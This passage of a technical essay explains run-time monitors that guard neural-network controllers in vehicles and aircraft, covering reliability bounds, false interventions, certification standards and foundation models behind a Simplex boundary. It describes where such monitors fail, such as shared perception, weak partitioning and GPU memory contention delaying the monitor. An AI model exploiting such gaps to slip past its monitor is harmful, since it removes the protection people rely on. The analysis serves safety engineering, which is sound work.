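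Testing the network mainly reduces how often the monitor intervenes. Suppose a network issues an unsafe command once in 10 hours of driving, and retraining it on the failures found in testing reduces this to once in 1,000 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would then experience emergency braking about once in three years instead of every ten days. Testers don't have to find every failure, because a missed one leads to an intervention rather than an accident, provided the monitor can detect the danger.

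Verifying a network is particularly useful when the network is small and is part of the monitor, as Biondi and colleagues suggested. Checking whether a state is in a complicated plant's recoverable set may require a large table or a slow calculation, and a small network can approximate the set quickly. For safety, engineers need to prove only that every state the network accepts is recoverable, because wrongly rejecting a state only causes a needless intervention.

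For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. Take the two-unit network

g(v) = ReLU(v) + 2 · ReLU(v − 10).

Between 0 and 20 m/s, the graph of g consists of two straight lines that join the points on the curve v²/10 at 0, 10 and 20 m/s. The curve bends upwards, so the lines never fall below it. A monitor that requires a distance of at least g(v) at the next check therefore never accepts an unrecoverable state, and it requires at most 2.5 metres more than necessary. A trained network for a real plant would have more units and inputs, and a verifier would make the comparison, but the property would have the same form. This property can be written down because it concerns distances and speeds, not the appearance of pedestrians.

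### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two components, because the same difficult situations may cause both to fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an exception. It grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failing when the reactor has to shut down was required to be at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

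Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Engineers may be wrong to think a system perfect, so they attach a probability to the claim. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

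1. If the simple system is perfect, the combination cannot fail. A failure therefore requires the complex system to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. If p_A is known, learning this fact does not change the probability that the complex system fails on a particular demand.

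The probabilities therefore multiply:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If a neural network fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its monitor is flawed, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. A network that drives continuously has a failure rate instead of a probability per demand, but Littlewood and Rushby show that the rate can be multiplied in the same way. If the network issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and has the same monitor, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which equals the European criterion for automated vehicles.

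The 10⁻⁴ is the probability that the monitor has the flaw, not a failure rate. Every car in a fleet runs the same monitor, so either all the monitors have the flaw or none do. If the fleet meets a million demands a year, the bound allows an average of 0.1 accidents a year. In the worst case, this average combines a 99.99% chance of no accidents with a 0.01% chance of about 1,000 a year until someone withdraws the cars.

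The calculation also treats p_A and p_B as known. In practice engineers have to estimate both, and one discovery can change both estimates. If the network fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, a monitor based on the same requirement is suspect too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault common to both systems:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

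They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which is also the recommended limit for such claims in British civil nuclear systems. With the figures above, the bound rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of it comes from C, so improving the network or the monitor would hardly lower it.

Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitors than about paired shutdown systems. A monitor can check properties taken directly from the safety case rather than from the detailed requirements that the complex system follows, so they think no separate allowance for shared misunderstandings is needed. They still add the failure rate of shared equipment, such as sensors. If a car's monitor and its driving network use the same learned perception, this rate includes failures to detect pedestrians, and it could easily exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour.

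Another way to handle uncertain estimates is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the combination fails on fewer than one in 10⁷ demands. This avoids choosing a value for C, but 15% is a lot of doubt for a safety claim.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed system. Even a formal proof does not make p_B zero, because the specification or the proof tool may be wrong. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the earlier work to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

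If the network gets no safety credit, p_A is 1 and the bound is p_B. To reach 10⁻⁷, the chance of a flaw in the monitor would then have to be one in ten million, a thousand times lower than the best value Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. A p_A of 10⁻³ would close this gap, and about 3,000 random demands without a failure would support that value. However, the 10⁻⁷ figure covers only accidental failures, because an intruder who controls the network's computer can make it fail at will, which returns p_A to 1.

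### The separate risk of false interventions

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong, and no second component makes up for this. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of such interventions by

M + f × q,

where M is the rate caused by shared equipment, q is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can trigger it needlessly, and f is how often a monitor with such a fault would intervene. If f is 10⁻³ per hour and q is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Whether this is low enough depends on what an intervention does to the plant.

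On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from several stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified, so it had not failed. The designers had chosen a property that was a poor indicator of a fault. Similarly, a perfect monitor with an overcautious recoverable set will often intervene needlessly, and the formula does not count those interventions.

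Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, would instead monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This could reveal the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

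### Rules that give credit for architecture

Aircraft designers can already use a monitor to reduce the evidence required of another component. Littlewood and Rushby cite a suggestion in the aircraft guidelines that a system requiring Level A, the highest level of assurance, could combine a Level C operational component with a Level A monitor. But Level C still requires conventional development evidence, so a trained network with no safety credit would not qualify.

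ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft, and it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. The untrusted component, called the "complex function", can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance, including machine learning. The standard instead requires assurance of the components around it, which are the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the "input manager" that checks incoming data. The more dangerous a failure of the complex function would be, the higher the level of assurance these components need.

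Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If D_R contains the states that at least one recovery function can handle, and D_M those in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, the system is covered only in

D_R ∩ D_M,

the states that belong to both sets. Designers must ensure that the system operates only there. In a car, a guard that detects only obstacles ahead would not cover a vehicle approaching from the side. Under a rule like this, the car would have to avoid junctions until its designers added another guard.

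Other mandatory requirements cover the time from a sensor reading to the end of the recovery, harmful jolts when control switches between controllers, and failures of the trusted components. But some important measures are only recommended, and ASTM says designers "should" set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching and use partitioning. A recommendation seems weak for partitioning, because the safety argument fails if the network can corrupt the monitor. The normal assurance process for the trusted components may well require partitioning anyway, but F3269 does not specify how to provide isolation, and hardware and software integration are outside its scope.

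The input manager is another weak point. It has to turn unassured data into data the monitor can trust, by checking that values are in range and consistent with each other. These checks can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, but they may accept a list of nearby objects that is missing a pedestrian.

ASTM also recommends that designers not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, so even a network given no credit should be designed well. The standard is meant to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, much as the original Simplex architecture let factories upgrade their control software. This is a considerable advantage for networks that developers retrain often.

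Following F3269 does not by itself certify an aircraft. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. ASTM intended the standard to help fill this gap and lists this edition as active. Cofer based the monitors for the taxiing aircraft on the previous edition, from 2017, and treated the learned component as the complex function.

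### Rules that focus on the network or the safety case

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the network itself. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning that assists a human. The concept paper's main requirement, "learning assurance", covers the training data, the training process and the resulting model. When this evidence is incomplete, additional protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, can address the remaining risk, but EASA does not offer a general exemption for networks behind a monitor.

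The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process for machine learning in aircraft. It is meant to work alongside the existing guidelines for whole aircraft systems, which determine how much assurance each component needs. If a system's architecture lowers the assurance a neural network needs, it would therefore do so mainly under those guidelines.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics. ISO 26262 lets designers divide a demanding safety requirement between two components and develop each to a lower safety level, if the two are sufficiently independent. Adding a conventional emergency brake might therefore reduce what developers have to demonstrate about the driving network, but it would be hard to show that a guard relying on the network's perception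 is independent enough.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of a fully automated vehicle. It does not prescribe a particular design, so developers can base much of their argument on a guard if they can defend that choice. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show when part of the safety argument may no longer hold. For example, a car may have to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often violates this, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument is probably wrong. These measurements can give early warning of problems in a network that a guard has so far kept from causing harm.

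Of these documents, F3269 comes closest to accepting a network with no safety credit. The others mostly allow architecture to reduce or supplement the evidence about the network, and none removes the need to justify the guard.

### The case for assuring the network itself

The main reason to assure the network is that a guard cannot detect some hazards. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) is a method for assuring it. According to Chance and colleagues, its six stages run alongside the development of a network trained on labelled examples. The developers derive performance and robustness requirements for the network from the safety requirements, and return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

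For the braking car, a requirement might be to locate every pedestrian to within half a metre while the car is still more than 27 metres away, at dusk and in rain as well as in daylight. The developers would have to show that the training data include these conditions and that the network meets the requirement in tests. Doing so may reveal, for instance, that the recordings contain few people crossing an unlit road with a bicycle. Finding such a gap before a crash is valuable even if the method does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

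Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work of this kind but do not think it amounts to assurance in most current applications. They want a safety argument without gaps, in which each step follows logically from the evidence and any remaining doubts pose negligible risk. They consider a report that a team tested a network to some standard much weaker than a justified claim that a certain kind of fault is absent. They think even formal proofs about networks often resemble static analysis, which rules out particular coding errors, more than a proof that a program does its whole job correctly.

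Koopman objects that a safety argument for a self-driving car cannot be purely deductive, because nobody can fully predict what happens on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that it can be, as long as engineers identify in the argument what is uncertain, so that they can monitor it or accept it as a known risk. This is a good reply, but it also supports the use of AMLAS, because engineers could be just as open in an AMLAS argument about their doubts over unusual pedestrians. The two sides would then disagree about how large those doubts are, and for camera networks nobody has shown that they are small enough.

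Simplex already has, on a small scale, what the proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" call for. The plant's equations serve as the world model, the set of unsafe states defines the specification, and there is a proof about the fallback. For a pendulum, this is ordinary engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the proposals as speculative therefore applies more to the ambition to model a city street, or society at large, than to the basic idea.

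In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby urge policymakers to regulate the deployed system, not just the AI model, and to encourage or require external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications. But they also expect some checkers to use AI, and want these to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A checker's perception may be simpler than the driving system's, which should make its reliability easier to demonstrate, but its developers would still need something like AMLAS to assure it.

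### Foundation models behind a Simplex boundary

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data. They include language models and models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a way to use them in vehicles and robots without trusting them. A model would help interpret the surroundings and suggest plans, but would not control the actuators directly. At run time, a Simplex layer would guard the learned controller.

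The proposal places an explicit description of the world between the foundation model and the rest of the system. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the model would output a position, a measure of uncertainty, the evidence for the classification and the conditions under which it should be reliable. If those conditions did not hold, the model would have to output "unknown". Conventional software could then check the description against written rules.

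This would make some errors easier to detect, such as a pedestrian who appears to move 20 metres in a tenth of a second. But if a pedestrian were missing from the description, a monitor that relied on it would have nothing to check. Any guard that shares the driving system's perception has the same weakness. The paper notes that errors in perception carry over into the description, and recommends against treating the description as unquestionable truth.

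Foundation models would also help engineers draft specifications and generate tests. The engineers would have to check that each draft specification is consistent, can be satisfied and matches the system's requirements. These checks would find many mistakes, but a specification that omits cyclists could pass if the requirements omit them too, so somebody still has to carry out a good hazard analysis.

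The paper presents a research agenda and lists the certification of such systems over their whole life as an open challenge. None of the prototypes with measurements described earlier put a foundation model behind a monitor and fallback, so they do not test the paper's central idea. On a computer whose processor and GPU share memory, like the one Zhang and Ma measured, a foundation model could also make the monitor late, even if all the model's commands were safe. Until somebody demonstrates effective limits on the GPU's memory traffic, the safest arrangement is to run the monitor and the fallback controller on a separate computer.
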